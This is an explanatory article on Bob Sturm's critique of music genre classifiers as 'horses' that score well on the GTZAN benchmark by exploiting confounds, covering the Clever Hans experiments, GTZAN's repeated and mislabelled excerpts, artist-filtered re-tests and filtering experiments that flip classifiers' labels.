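# "Horse" systems in music information retrieval: music classifiers that score well by using irrelevant cues

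## Music benchmarks, Clever Hans and the meaning of "horse"

Music information retrieval (MIR) is research on using computers to extract information from music, such as a recording's genre, tempo or mood. Much of the work is building classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "jazz" or "sad" to a recording. Researchers test these programs on benchmarks, which are shared collections of labeled recordings. In the 2000s, scores rose so much that some researchers began to compare the programs with human listeners.

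Bob Sturm, who worked on the problem at Aalborg University Copenhagen and later at Queen Mary University of London, thought that high benchmark scores proved much less than they seemed to. In *A simple method to determine if a music information retrieval system is a "horse"* (2014), he used "horse" to mean a system that appears to solve a problem but works by using characteristics irrelevant to it. The name comes from Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Whether to take seriously the suspicion that a high-scoring music classifier is a "horse" depends on how the classifier works and what its score measures.

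### From a recording to a label

A computer receives a recording as a long list of numbers. Sturm (2016) points out in *The "Horse" Inside* that ten seconds of single-channel sound, sampled 22,050 times a second, is 220,500 numbers. Hardly any of them means much alone, so the first stage of the system, the feature extractor, reduces them to a shorter list of measurements called features. The second stage, the classifier in the narrow sense, turns the features into a label. If E is the extractor and C the classifier, the label for a recording r is C(E(r)), so C cannot use anything E has discarded. If the features contain no information about rhythm, the system isn't recognising a waltz by its rhythm, however well it scores.

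*Musical Genre Classification of Audio Signals* (Tzanetakis and Cook, 2002) describes the best-known early example. The system cuts the sound into 23-millisecond slices and measures each slice in several ways. One measurement, the spectral centroid, is the centre of gravity of the frequencies present and is higher for brighter sounds. Another counts how often the waveform crosses zero, a rough index of noisiness. The system then takes the means and variances of these measurements over one-second windows, because people need more than 23 milliseconds to hear the "texture" of a sound. For rhythm, it builds a histogram of the periodicities in the recording between 40 and 200 beats per minute. *The Automatic Musicologist*, a Swarthmore College project on the same data, describes how such a procedure reduces a half-minute track to 30 numbers, of which 19 describe timbre, 6 rhythm and 5 pitch.

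The classifier's builders give it lists of features with their labels, but no definition of jazz. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier until it maps features to labels as well as it can. The classifier can use any pattern in the 30 numbers that separates the jazz recordings from the others, whether or not that pattern is musical.

### What the score measures

Researchers test a trained system on recordings that were not used in training and compare its answers with the dataset's labels, called the ground truth. A figure of merit is a number that summarizes how well they agree. There are several, and they can give conflicting results. Suppose a test set holds 80 recordings labelled rock and 20 labelled jazz, and the system answers as follows.

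| System's answer | Labelled rock | Labelled jazz |
|---|---|---|
| "Rock" | 64 | 4 |
| "Jazz" | 16 | 16 |

In this confusion table, the diagonal counts the recordings where the system agrees with the labels, and the other cells show which label it mistook for which. Accuracy is the share of all recordings that the system labels correctly, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. A class's recall is the share of its recordings that the system labels correctly, here 64/80 for rock and 16/20 for jazz. Normalised accuracy is the mean recall over the classes, which is also 0.80. Each class also has an F-score, F = 2PR/(P + R), where R is recall and P is precision, the share of the system's answers for that class that agree with the labels. For jazz, P is 16/32 and R is 16/20, so the F-score is 0.62. For rock it is 0.86.

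A program that answers "rock" every time, without examining the sound, has the same accuracy as before, 0.80, and a better F-score for rock, 0.89. Only its normalised accuracy of 0.50 and its F-score of zero for jazz reveal the problem. The same effect occurs with real data. In *Evaluating music emotion recognition*, Sturm (2013) calculated that, for a set of songs with the tags "happy" and "sad", a program that always answered "happy" would earn an F-score of 0.83 for that class.

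A well-chosen score exposes a system that merely guesses, but not one that tells the two groups apart because, say, the jazz recordings are older and have more hiss. Such a system could label every recording correctly, filling the diagonal of the table and leaving the other cells empty. All these scores are calculated from this table, which contains only labels and no record of what in the sound led to them.

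### How the field tested itself

Almost everyone in genre recognition nevertheless tested their systems by comparing answers with labels. Sturm surveyed 467 publications on the subject and reported that over 91% of the experimental work (397 of 435 papers) used this design, which he named Classify. Accuracy was the most common measure, appearing in 82% of the publications. Confusion tables appeared in 32%, and only about half of those came with any musical discussion of the mistakes. Over 58% of the work used private data, which made the experiments hard for outsiders to repeat. Only twelve works used human judges to evaluate a system. Sturm found no discussion in any of the 467 publications of validity, the degree to which an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it.

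The dominant public dataset was GTZAN, which Tzanetakis and Cook compiled for their 2002 paper. It has 1,000 half-minute excerpts, a hundred in each of ten genres. In *The State of the Art Ten Years After*, Sturm (2014) counted 100 works that used it. Of these, 96 used the Classify design, and 49 used no other dataset. Dozens of teams had put different systems through the same test for a decade, which seems like a good way to tell whether the field was advancing.

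Tzanetakis and Cook's original accuracy was 61%, and by 2009 published accuracies had passed 90%. When Sturm plotted the results of about 100 systems by year, the best score rose until 2009 and then stopped rising. He marked six of the results as incorrect, and in one group of results the true labels had accidentally been used in the classification. The dataset also has faults, including repeated and mislabelled excerpts. Still, most of the reported accuracies were well above 61%, and random choice among ten equal classes would give 10%.

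Tzanetakis and Cook considered even their score of 61% comparable to those reported for human listeners. Bergstra and colleagues, whose system came first for accuracy in a 2005 evaluation campaign, wondered in 2006 whether automatic methods might already learn genres more efficiently than some people do. In 2013 Humphrey and colleagues took the flattening of scores as a sign that progress had slowed or stalled. All three interpretations assume that the score tracks the ability to recognise genre. Sturm questioned whether there had been any progress at all.

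If the aim is to reproduce the labels of GTZAN, it is fair to say that machine learning is meant to get most cases right, and that no one could seriously prefer a system with an accuracy of 0.5 to one with 0.8. But those labels are already known, so nobody needs a machine to supply them. People care about the score because they take it to show that the system has learned what makes disco disco, and would therefore recognise disco it has never met. Whether the score does show this is a separate question, much like the one psychologists in Berlin had faced a century earlier with the horse Clever Hans.

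### Pfungst and Clever Hans

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who had taught him patiently and showed him to the public for free. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof. He appeared to add, read, tell the date and name musical notes, for strangers as well as for his owner. In September 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf concluded that no trick was involved. The commission seems to have been right that nobody was cheating, but its finding did not show that Hans could add.

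Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst took up the remaining question. His book *Clever Hans* (published in German in 1907 and in English in 1911) describes how he posed the same kinds of problem under two conditions, one in which the questioner knew the answer and one in which nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. To test reading, the experimenters showed Hans numerals on cards that they could not see themselves.

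| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a word on a placard | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans's apparent musical talent also depended on the questioner knowing the answer. Pfungst played notes on a small instrument in a room next to the stall. In 20 trials where the questioner didn't know the note, Hans named only one correctly. The correct response in that trial was three taps, a number he tended to give to all sorts of questions. When the questioner knew the note, Hans made no mistakes.

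Hans was evidently picking up something from the questioner. To find out through which sense, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and asked questions from beside him, then stepped forward into view and asked again. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could certainly see the questioner, but only 6% of 35 when he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so their discomfort cannot explain the difference. Hans struggled hard to get a look at Pfungst, who could not tell in another 11 trials whether the horse had succeeded and counted these separately. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, 39 of 108 trials were doubtful in this way, and Hans got 72% of them right. Von Osten counted these as trials in which the horse could not see, which made it appear that Hans needed no visual signs.

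The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they were waiting for, their heads jerked slightly and involuntarily upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst first tried to confirm this order of events with stopwatches, with one observer timing the horse and another the questioner. The results for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, were untidy. The jerk came first in more than half of the trials in only three of six series. Pfungst got much better evidence by producing the cue on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 instead of 7. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results.

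Many observers missed the movement because it was minute. Even people who watched Pfungst closely never noticed it if they didn't know what to look for. Schillings, a regular questioner, tried to disturb the horse with movements, but Hans didn't respond to those particular ones, so Schillings understandably could conclude that sight played no part. The horse's errors also misled people. If the movement came a moment late, Hans tapped once too often or stopped his hoof in the air, which looked just like a pupil's slip in counting. Genre researchers have been similarly reassured by confusion tables showing that a system mistakes rock for metal but never classical music for hip hop, as a person might, though such reasonable-looking mistakes are weak evidence of reasoning.

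### What makes a system a horse

Sturm's definition is based on this story. *On horses in MIR* (2014), a message he sent to colleagues after his sudden mention of horses in a conference talk confused people, quotes the definition from his article. A horse appears capable of a remarkable human feat, such as recognising genre from an audio signal, while "actually working by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)". A confound is a property of the data that varies with the label but is not what the label describes. If most of the metal in a collection comes from loud modern CDs and most of the blues from old records, loudness and hiss are confounds for genre. Sturm lists fidelity, bandwidth, loudness and dynamic compression (the narrowing of the gap between quiet and loud passages) among the properties that the usual experiments did not control.

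The parallel with Clever Hans is inexact because Hans took his cues from a person in front of him, whereas a music classifier takes them from its dataset. The people who assembled the dataset introduced those cues unknowingly. Sturm compared the two for general readers in Queen Mary University of London's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, suggesting that human-level accuracy may itself be a sign of unintentional cues from the experimenter.

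This undermines the inference that a system must be using musical information if it reproduces far more labels than random choice would, though it does not show that any given system is a horse. Tzanetakis and Cook, in a passage that Sturm quotes, concluded from such a result that their features "provide some information about musical genre and therefore musical content in general". Beating chance rules out luck, but a system can also beat chance by exploiting a confound, and if the confound follows the labels closely enough, the system will score as high as one that has learned about music. Raising the accuracy from 80% to 100% does not help to decide between these explanations, because both predict the higher score. Similarly, Hans got 98% of the numerals right when the questioner knew the answer, which would be expected whether he was reading the numerals or watching the questioner's head.

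Keeping the test recordings separate from the training recordings does not solve the problem either. Sturm retells a well-known machine-learning story about a program meant to detect military tanks in photographs. Its developers properly split their pictures into a training set and a test set, and the program did very well on both but failed on new pictures. In the original collection, one kind of photograph had been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and the program had learned to recognize the weather. The story may not have happened exactly like that, but splitting a collection in two does leave the same confound in each half.

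In reply to Sturm's message, Thibault Langlois said he thought the problem lay mostly with the datasets. A system trained on a very large collection and tested on a completely distinct one, he suggested, would be less likely to be a horse. This is good advice, and it would have exposed the tank detector. How much it helps with music depends on whether the irrelevant cue still matches the labels in the second collection. If record producers everywhere make metal louder than folk, a system that classifies by loudness will score well on both collections. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) discusses the debate in retrospect and presents Sturm's point as a general one about uncontrolled factors, which endanger the conclusions that people draw from such experiments.

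Telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment in which they predict different results. Pfungst's test with blinders is a model, because he kept the question the same and removed only the suspected cue. The counterpart for a music classifier is an irrelevant transformation, a change to a recording that should not alter the right answer for a human listener. For example, a disco track is still plainly disco after the treble is turned down a little. If the system now answers "classical", it was relying on something the listener doesn't need. The experimenter also has to show that the change has not simply spoiled the recording. Pfungst made the equivalent check by asking some questions in full view of the horse while it wore the blinders.

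Sturm insisted that calling a system a horse "is not meant to be an aspersion". A horse may be useful, depending on what people want it for, and he called an explicit statement of that purpose a use case. In his formal version, a use case specifies the music, the recordings of it that the system will receive, the descriptions it may give and the criteria for success. His example is Shazam, the service that names a song from a few seconds of sound. The music is whatever appears on the specific recordings in Shazam's database, the inputs are ten-second recordings of it, the descriptions are artists, titles and similar details, and success might mean finding the right song in a noisy bar, or selling more music. Shazam should use the peculiarities of a particular recording, but these are a confound when the task is recognising disco, although people dispute which characteristics are relevant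 to a genre. Whether a measurement is a sound basis for a system's answers therefore depends on the task, and reporting only an accuracy on GTZAN leaves the intended task unstated.

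## Errors and repeated artists in the GTZAN dataset

Tzanetakis and Cook kept no list of the artists and songs in GTZAN when they compiled it. For the next ten years, researchers who downloaded the dataset got 1,000 sound files named only by genre and number, such as "country.00015.wav". According to *The GTZAN dataset* (Sturm, 2013), Tzanetakis had not made it specifically for genre recognition. It became the benchmark because researchers could obtain it.

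GTZAN lasts eight hours and twenty minutes, so one person could listen to all of it in a day. Yet among the 100 works that used it, Sturm found only five by other people that gave any sign that someone had listened to it. In one of these, from 2006, Bergstra and colleagues reported that the excerpts sounded well labelled and that no artist seemed to appear twice. Li and Sleep had noticed in 2005 that files with neighbouring numbers tended to sound alike. In 2010, Seyerlehner and colleagues listened to some of the songs and suspected that certain artists appeared several times.

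### What the dataset contains

In *An Analysis of the GTZAN Music Genre Dataset* (2012), Sturm published the first index of the dataset's artists and titles. He began with an audio fingerprinting service, which reduces a recording to a compact pattern and looks for the same pattern in a database of about 30 million songs. The service recognised 606 excerpts, but not always correctly. For example, it identified Metallica's performance of the "Imperial March" from *Star Wars* as a track on a CD meant to help people sleep. Sturm corrected such errors and identified more excerpts by searching for their lyrics, checking track listings on Amazon and asking friends. By 2013 he had identified all but 81. The 1,000 excerpts come from between 248 and 329 artists.

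Sturm found exact repetitions by comparing the fingerprints of every pair of excerpts and listening to the pairs that matched. He found the other faults by using the index and playing the entire dataset. The counts below come from the 2014 version of his catalogue, except the last, which is a tally of the damaged excerpts he lists.

| Fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition of an excerpt | 50 | One excerpt of Queen's "Tie Your Mother Down" is in both Rock and Metal |
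| Another excerpt of the same recording (suspected) | 21 | Two parts of Vince Gill's "Never Knew Lonely" are in Country |
| Another version of the same song | 13 | Metal has Metallica's "Enter Sandman" and a parody of it |
| Possible mislabelling | 52 | Two orchestral pieces by Leonard Bernstein are in Jazz |
| Static, clipping or other damage | 14 | The last 25 seconds of one reggae excerpt are useless |

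The repetitions are the most certain errors in Sturm's catalogue, because anyone can check them by ear. The mislabellings are less certain because they depend on how genres such as country and metal are defined, and Sturm's count changed when he changed his criteria. In 2012 he relied mainly on musicological descriptions of each genre and found 44 conspicuous mislabellings and 64 contentious ones. A year later he used the tags that listeners give songs on last.fm and found 93.

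The figure of 52 comes from a simpler rule, also using tags. Sturm first collected the tags that recur in each GTZAN category. For each song, he then gave every category a number of votes, based on how widely listeners had applied that category's tags to the song. "Johnnie Can't Dance" by Wayne Toups & Zydecajun, which is in Country, had the tag "zydeco" with a weight of 100 and "cajun" with a weight of 50. Both tags recur in GTZAN's Blues, which includes 24 excerpts by two zydeco musicians, so Blues received 150 votes and Country only 16. Sturm concluded only that a system trained on this dataset might reasonably call the song blues, not that it is a blues song. He estimated that a perfect system following these votes could score as low as 94.8% against the official labels. Mislabelling therefore lowers a good system's score by about five points at most, which is small compared with the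 effect of repeated artists.

Nine artists supply all 100 blues excerpts. Bob Marley accounts for 35 of the reggae excerpts and Britney Spears for 24 of the pop excerpts. Coleman Hawkins has at least 28 of the jazz excerpts, including both excerpts in all 13 pairs of exact duplicates in that category. Disco is the most varied category, with at least 55 artists. Repeated artists become a problem when a researcher divides the excerpts into training and test sets without regard to who is playing, though Sturm did not consider the repetition a fault in itself.

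### How a repeated artist raises the score

Fifty-five of the papers on GTZAN used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the excerpts into ten parts, trains the system on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test set. If the division is random, many duplicates are split between the training and test sets, and so are many excerpts by the same artist.

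The effect is easiest to follow with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the features of every training excerpt and gives a new excerpt the label of the most similar stored one. Suppose one copy of a Coleman Hawkins excerpt is in the training set and the other is in the test set. The two copies have the same features, so the distance between them is zero, and the classifier gives the test copy the training copy's label, "jazz". This counts as correct because both copies have the same label in the dataset, and it would count as correct even if that label were wrong.

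Two different Bob Marley songs have different features, but they share a voice and often a band. If they come from the same album, they probably also share a studio and the final processing that sets loudness and tonal balance. A classifier that matches one Marley song with another will label it reggae without having learned anything that helps it recognize reggae by other artists, such as Burning Spear.

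Suppose a hypothetical test has 100 excerpts, ten from each of ten genres. The system being tested can recognise artists from the training set and repeat their labels, but it has no other way to identify genre. For all other artists it guesses at random and is right one time in ten. Five test excerpts have an exact copy in the training set, and another 55 are by artists who appear there. The system gets these 60 right and guesses the other 40, so its expected score is 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 64%, slightly higher than the 61% that Tzanetakis and Cook reported in 2002. If no artist appears in both the training and test sets, the expected score falls to 10%. Deleting only the five exact copies would lower the score only slightly, because the system would still recognise the artists of 55 of the remaining 95 excerpts.

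Sturm credits Mandel and Ellis with reporting in 2005 that results are inflated when songs from one album are in both the training and test sets, and Pampalk and colleagues with reporting the same year that this also happens with songs by one artist. The usual remedy is an artist filter, which puts all of an artist's recordings in the same set. MIREX, the annual evaluation campaign for music information retrieval, applies one in several of its tasks. Artist filtering was hardly possible with GTZAN because nobody had the artists' names. Li and Sleep approximated it in one experiment by splitting the files by number, which roughly works because GTZAN mostly keeps an artist's excerpts together.

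### Whether the faults affect all systems equally

Some reviewers of Sturm's work replied that the faults did not matter when comparing systems, and Sturm found the same argument in a published paper. All the systems were tested on the same 1,000 excerpts, so if the faults raised every score by a similar amount, the system with the higher score would still be the better one. The argument is reasonable, and if it were right, ten years of comparisons on GTZAN could still be valid even though the individual scores were too high.

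Sturm tested it with five kinds of system. Three used the same simple measurements of the sound's spectrum. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the other two, minimum distance and minimum Mahalanobis distance, fitted a statistical distribution to each genre. The remaining two systems, SRCAM and MAPsCAT, had achieved some of the highest published scores. SRCAM represents a test excerpt as a combination of a few training excerpts, so it behaves somewhat like a nearest-neighbour classifier. MAPsCAT uses the scattering transform, a cascade of filters that describes how the energy in each frequency band fluctuates over time.

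To train and test the systems, he split GTZAN in half in four ways: at random, at random after removing 67 repetitions and two distorted excerpts, with an artist filter, and with both the filter and the removals. He repeated the process ten times for the random splits, for a total of 220 trained systems.

Removing the repetitions made little difference except to the nearest-neighbour classifier, whose normalised accuracy fell from 0.63 to just under 0.60. This is to be expected because that classifier looks for the closest match, so it gains most from an exact copy. A single copy has little effect on a distribution fitted to all the excerpts of a genre.

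The artist filter lowered every score, by 7 points for the minimum-distance classifier and 25 for MAPsCAT. SRCAM lost 22 points when Sturm applied the filter and also removed the repetitions. Its F-score for blues fell by 62 points, although Blues contains no exact repetitions and no second excerpts of the same recording. Blues has excerpts by only nine artists, so under a random split nearly every blues excerpt in the test set is by an artist who is also in the training set.

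The artist filter also changed the ranking, with the nearest-neighbour classifier dropping to last place and SRCAM remaining first. To compare two systems, Sturm took the excerpts that only one of them had labelled correctly and tested whether one system had labelled more of these correctly than chance would explain. MAPsCAT was significantly better than all three simple systems with random splits, but its difference from two of them was no longer significant with the artist filter.

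This one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that all systems benefit equally, but it does not show that the published rankings are mostly wrong. The best of the five systems was still the best, and Sturm had only one artist-filtered division, made by hand. Nobody knows how far the other published results would fall with an artist filter. MAPsCAT and SRCAM each scored 83% in earlier tests, higher than 56 of the published results that Sturm plotted, but both scored below 56% with the filter.

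The artist filter also makes the task harder in a legitimate way. In one half of the test, the systems learned blues from John Lee Hooker, Kelly Joe Phelps, Buckwheat Zydeco and Magic Slim, and then had to recognise it in Robert Johnson and Stevie Ray Vaughan, among others. A system that had learned musical features of blues, but too narrow a set of them, would also score lower. The lower score is a better guide to how a system will perform on unfamiliar artists, but it doesn't show which cues the system used. Sturm therefore looked at SRCAM's mistakes involving classical music, one of its two best genres. SRCAM labelled songs by Celine Dion and Led Zeppelin as classical, and the first movement of Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony as rock. These mistakes are hard to explain if SRCAM recognises classical music in anything like the way a listener does.

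### Re-tests on a fault-filtered split

Researchers next tested deep networks on a cleaned-up GTZAN. These networks pass their input through several layers of simple computing units and learn their own features. Hamel and Eck had reported an accuracy of about 84% on random splits of GTZAN, and Sigtia and Dixon about 83%. Both groups concluded that the learned features were better than the usual hand-designed ones. In *Are deep neural networks really learning relevant features?*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2014) reported at a workshop that the results changed dramatically once they took the dataset's faults into account.

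In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (2015), Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen removed 70 repeated or distorted files from GTZAN. They divided the remaining 930 by hand into 443 excerpts for training, 197 for validation (choosing settings during training) and 290 for testing, with no artist in more than one set. They then rebuilt the Sigtia and Dixon system in 16 variants, which differed in network size, training method and the layer that supplied the features. All 16 scored 28 to 37 points lower on this "fault-filtered" split than on a random one.

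*Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, 2016) examined systems by Andén and Mallat using the same 290 test excerpts. The systems' published accuracies ranged from about 81% to 91%. Most of them used versions of the scattering transform, and later versions added more layers of filters. The table gives normalised accuracies in per cent for some of the systems in both studies.

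| Features | Tested by | Random split | Fault-filtered split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, all layers | Kereliuk and colleagues | 81.2 | 49.0 |
| Deep network, second layer | Kereliuk and colleagues | 80.0 | 50.3 |
| Ordinary spectral features | Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues | 78.0 | 53.3 |
| Scattering, one layer | Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues | 79.2 | 55.0 |
| Scattering, two layers | Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues | 88.0 | 66.5 |
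| Scattering, three layers | Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues | 83.6 | 68.3 |

The deep networks scored slightly higher than the ordinary spectral features on the random splits but slightly lower on the fault-filtered split. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different classifiers and the second had more training data (640 excerpts, since it needed no validation set). Even so, it gives little support to the idea that the networks had learned better features. The scattering systems with two or three layers held up best. They lost between 15 and 22 points but still classified about two-thirds of the test excerpts correctly, with artists absent from the training data. The three-layer system scored lower than the two-layer system on the random split and slightly higher on the filtered one, but a difference of two points means little with only 290 test excerpts.

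Some reviewers told Sturm that researchers had already stopped using GTZAN, or should. He replied that more papers had used it between 2010 and 2012 than in its first eight years, and that none of them mentioned any agreement to discard it. Andén and Mallat published their systems' GTZAN results in 2014, two years after the first catalogue of the dataset's faults, but their cross-validation did not account for those faults. Sturm wanted people to keep using GTZAN with its contents in mind, because a newer or larger dataset may have the same faults without anyone having looked for them. The Latin Music Database, which Kereliuk and colleagues also used, has 213 replicas among its 3,229 tracks.

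A fault-filtered split removes only the confounds that someone has catalogued. The scattering systems, for instance, also used sound too low for people to hear, which rearranging the artists would not have revealed. An experimenter has to change the recordings to find a cue of that kind.

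## Genre classifiers tested by filtering the sound

A filter makes some frequencies in a recording quieter and leaves others alone, like the tone control on a radio. The tune, words, beat and instruments all remain, so mild filtering is a convenient irrelevant transformation for testing a genre classifier.

When Porter and Neuringer taught pigeons to tell two kinds of music apart in 1984, they tested whether the birds were responding to loudness or to quirks of the playback equipment. In *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, Sturm (2012) tested two leading genre classifiers with a similar aim. He examined their most persistent mistakes, filtered their input, and had them pick out music they rated as typical of each genre. In 2013 he studied the mistakes of the same two systems again, along with those of a third.

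### The three systems

Two of the three systems, SRCAM and MAPsCAT, are the ones that lost more than 20 points when Sturm kept each artist's excerpts in the same half of GTZAN. The third, AdaBFFs, is his reconstruction of the system Bergstra and colleagues used to win the 2005 evaluation campaign.

AdaBFFs cuts a recording into slices of 46 milliseconds and takes 60 measurements of each. Forty of these describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and most of the rest describe how the energy is spread between low and high frequencies. It then calculates the mean and variance of each measurement over three seconds, which gives 120 numbers. The classifier consists of 2,500 very simple rules. Each rule checks whether one of the 120 numbers is above a threshold, then casts a vote of +1 or −1 for every genre. If v₁(x) is the first rule's list of votes on the features x, and w₁ is the weight of that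 rule, the scores for the ten genres are

f(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + w₂₅₀₀v₂₅₀₀(x).

Training adds the rules one at a time, choosing each rule and its weight to reduce the remaining errors. To label a whole excerpt, the system adds up each genre's scores across all its three-second stretches and picks the genre with the highest total.

SRCAM uses a model of the ear to split the sound into frequency bands. It measures how strongly the level in each band fluctuates at eight rates, from 2 to 256 times a second, which gives 768 numbers. The system then approximates these numbers with a weighted sum of the features of a few training excerpts. For each genre, it keeps only that genre's excerpts in the sum and measures how far the result is from the original numbers. It chooses the genre with the smallest distance as the label.

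MAPsCAT fits a statistical distribution to the scattering features of each genre and chooses the genre whose distribution makes the new excerpt most probable.

In the 2012 experiments, the mean accuracy on GTZAN was 77.6% for AdaBFFs and 82.0% for SRCAM. MAPsCAT scored about as well as SRCAM. Bergstra and colleagues had reported 83% for the original version of AdaBFFs, and Sturm suggested that they may have used more elaborate rules. In 2013 he reached about 80% with rules that each used two tests instead of one. The published system that SRCAM was based on had scored above 90%, but it had accidentally used the true labels. Without that error it scored around 60%, much lower than Sturm's modified version.

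All three systems depend heavily on the spectrum. A filter that weakens some bands can push many of AdaBFFs's 120 numbers across their thresholds, and it can change which training excerpts SRCAM uses to rebuild a song. Whether a mild filter changes the label depends on how much other evidence the system has.

### Mistakes that never went away

Sturm ran cross-validation ten times, each with a different division of GTZAN, so every excerpt received ten labels from versions of the system trained on different data. He then picked out the excerpts that received the same wrong label all ten times. These are the system's most consistent errors, since it would probably label an excerpt on the border between two genres correctly in some of the runs.

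For the 100 disco excerpts, AdaBFFs made 10 such errors and SRCAM made 12. Sturm thought some of them forgivable, such as both systems' failure to label as disco a slow passage in which Barbra Streisand and Donna Summer sing over piano and strings, with no drums or bass. Others are harder to excuse. AdaBFFs always labelled ABBA's "Dancing Queen" rock, and SRCAM always labelled "Kung Fu Fighting" hip hop and "Funkytown" reggae. Both systems also always labelled the Rolling Stones' "Honky Tonk Woman" disco. MAPsCAT, which Sturm added in 2013, labelled ABBA's "Mamma Mia" metal every time and ranked rock second, although its F-score for metal was high.

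He found that the systems were mostly no less certain about these excerpts than about those they labelled correctly. The scores for AdaBFFs's persistent errors on disco were generally within the normal range of those for its reliably correct answers, and he found much the same for the other two systems. AdaBFFs and MAPsCAT often ranked the right label second, but they ranked it much lower for some excerpts. All three systems always labelled Heatwave's "Always and Forever" country, and the right label, disco, ranked about fifth for AdaBFFs and SRCAM and eighth for MAPsCAT.

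A disagreement with GTZAN can also count in a system's favour, because some of the dataset's labels are wrong. The Sugarhill Gang's "Rapper's Delight" is in Disco, and both AdaBFFs and MAPsCAT firmly labelled it hip hop. Among the mislabelled disco excerpts on which each system consistently disagreed with the dataset, AdaBFFs gave a better label to four of six, SRCAM to two of five and MAPsCAT to two of six. This is some evidence that the systems, especially AdaBFFs, had learned something about genre, but there were very few excerpts.

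Sturm ran a listening test to judge the remaining errors without relying on his own taste. Twenty-four people who had first identified the genres of ten clear examples heard 12-second excerpts, each with one label from the dataset and one from a system, and had to say which label a person had chosen. The table shows how often a majority mistook the system's label for the human one.

| System | Disco excerpts that it always gave some other label | Other excerpts that it always labelled disco |
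|---|---|---|
| AdaBFFs | 2 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| SRCAM | 0 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| MAPsCAT | 1 of 11 | 0 of 12 |

The listeners usually had no trouble telling the labels apart. They mainly had difficulty choosing between disco and pop, and some complained that neither label fitted. For "Mamma Mia", they could choose metal or disco but wanted pop.

This is good evidence that the systems' worst mistakes are unlike a person's. It is weaker evidence about their correct answers, which are far more numerous, since a system that had learned something real but narrow about disco could also label ABBA absurdly. Pfungst had to change the test conditions to discover how Hans worked, because collecting the horse's wrong answers would not have been enough. Sturm's experiment likewise changed the conditions for the classifiers by filtering the sound.

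### One country song, ten genres

For this experiment, Sturm trained both 2012 systems on all of GTZAN. He passed 30-second excerpts through a bank of 94 narrow filters covering 110 Hz to about 9,000 Hz, each of which he could turn on or off. Sound below 110 Hz always went through. He added the outputs together to make a version of each excerpt with gaps in its spectrum, and each system labelled that version.

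His main example was "Big Balls in Cowtown" by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys, a Western swing song that both systems correctly labelled country. He got AdaBFFs to give it each of the ten genre labels, and SRCAM to give it eight, by choosing which filters to turn off. With most of the filters still on, AdaBFFs labelled it disco, pop, reggae or rock, and SRCAM labelled it disco, jazz, pop or reggae. These labels are stronger evidence than the full count because the others apparently took heavier filtering.

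The systems behaved similarly with songs by Megadeth and Bell Biv DeVoe, and with a blues excerpt from GTZAN. They misclassified a filtered copy of the blues excerpt even though both had been trained on the original with its correct label.

Sturm treated the filtering as irrelevant because, he argued, people can recognise any of these ten genres on AM or FM radio. He listened to the filtered excerpts and judged that nobody would confuse the genres as the systems had. He described many of the changes as perceptually minor, but in this experiment he did not test the filtered versions on a panel of listeners. He also did not report how many filters he tried before he found the ones that worked.

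Sturm nevertheless concluded that because such simple transformations fooled the systems, "they cannot possibly be listening to the music", in a post quoted by Durusau (2013) in *Classification accuracy is not enough*. In *The State of the Art Ten Years After*, he wrote that a system's performance "plummets" when the confounds break. The 2012 filtering experiment involved only a handful of songs and produced no overall score, so it cannot establish a fall in performance. It does show that, for these songs, changing the spectral balance was enough to outweigh whatever else the systems had measured.

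### Typical music, according to the systems

In his third test, Sturm had each system choose its own examples, since a system that has learned what reggae is should be able to pick out something that sounds like reggae.

Sturm made mixtures from the 1,198 short loops that come with Apple's GarageBand, a program for making music from ready-made parts. The loops include disco drum patterns, country banjo, jazz piano and similar phrases for most of the genres in GTZAN. Sturm's program picked four loops at random, repeated each to fill 30 seconds and played them together. It kept a mixture only if a system classified it with very high confidence. AdaBFFs had to give the genre a probability above 0.999, and SRCAM's confidence in the genre had to be at least 1.7 times its confidence in any other. About one mixture in five passed.

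Sturm took one excerpt per genre from those each system had selected, 20 excerpts in all, and played them to people who had first labeled ten real excerpts from GTZAN correctly. The 20 people who passed this screening heard about ten seconds of each selected excerpt and picked one of the ten genres for it.

The listeners averaged 1.85 right answers out of 20, while guessing would average two. The best listener got four right, which a guesser would match or beat about 13% of the time, and two listeners got none. They had found the real excerpts easy but the mixtures very hard, and many of the mixtures sounded to them like several genres at once. When they agreed on a genre, it was usually the wrong one. SRCAM's example of reggae had a loud banjo, and 90% of the listeners called it country. AdaBFFs's example of rock had a prominent walking bass, and 70% called it jazz.

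The result is less precise than 400 answers from 20 listeners suggest, because everyone heard the same 20 excerpts, with only one per genre from each system. The banjo excerpt alone accounts for 18 wrong answers. The test also lacked a comparison with excerpts that a person had assembled from the same loops. Four randomly chosen loops may rarely sound like any genre, so even an excellent classifier may have had poor material to choose from. The systems' high confidence still counts against them. A good classifier might reasonably assign no genre to a muddle of loops with a banjo in it, but it would hardly label the mixture reggae with such high confidence.

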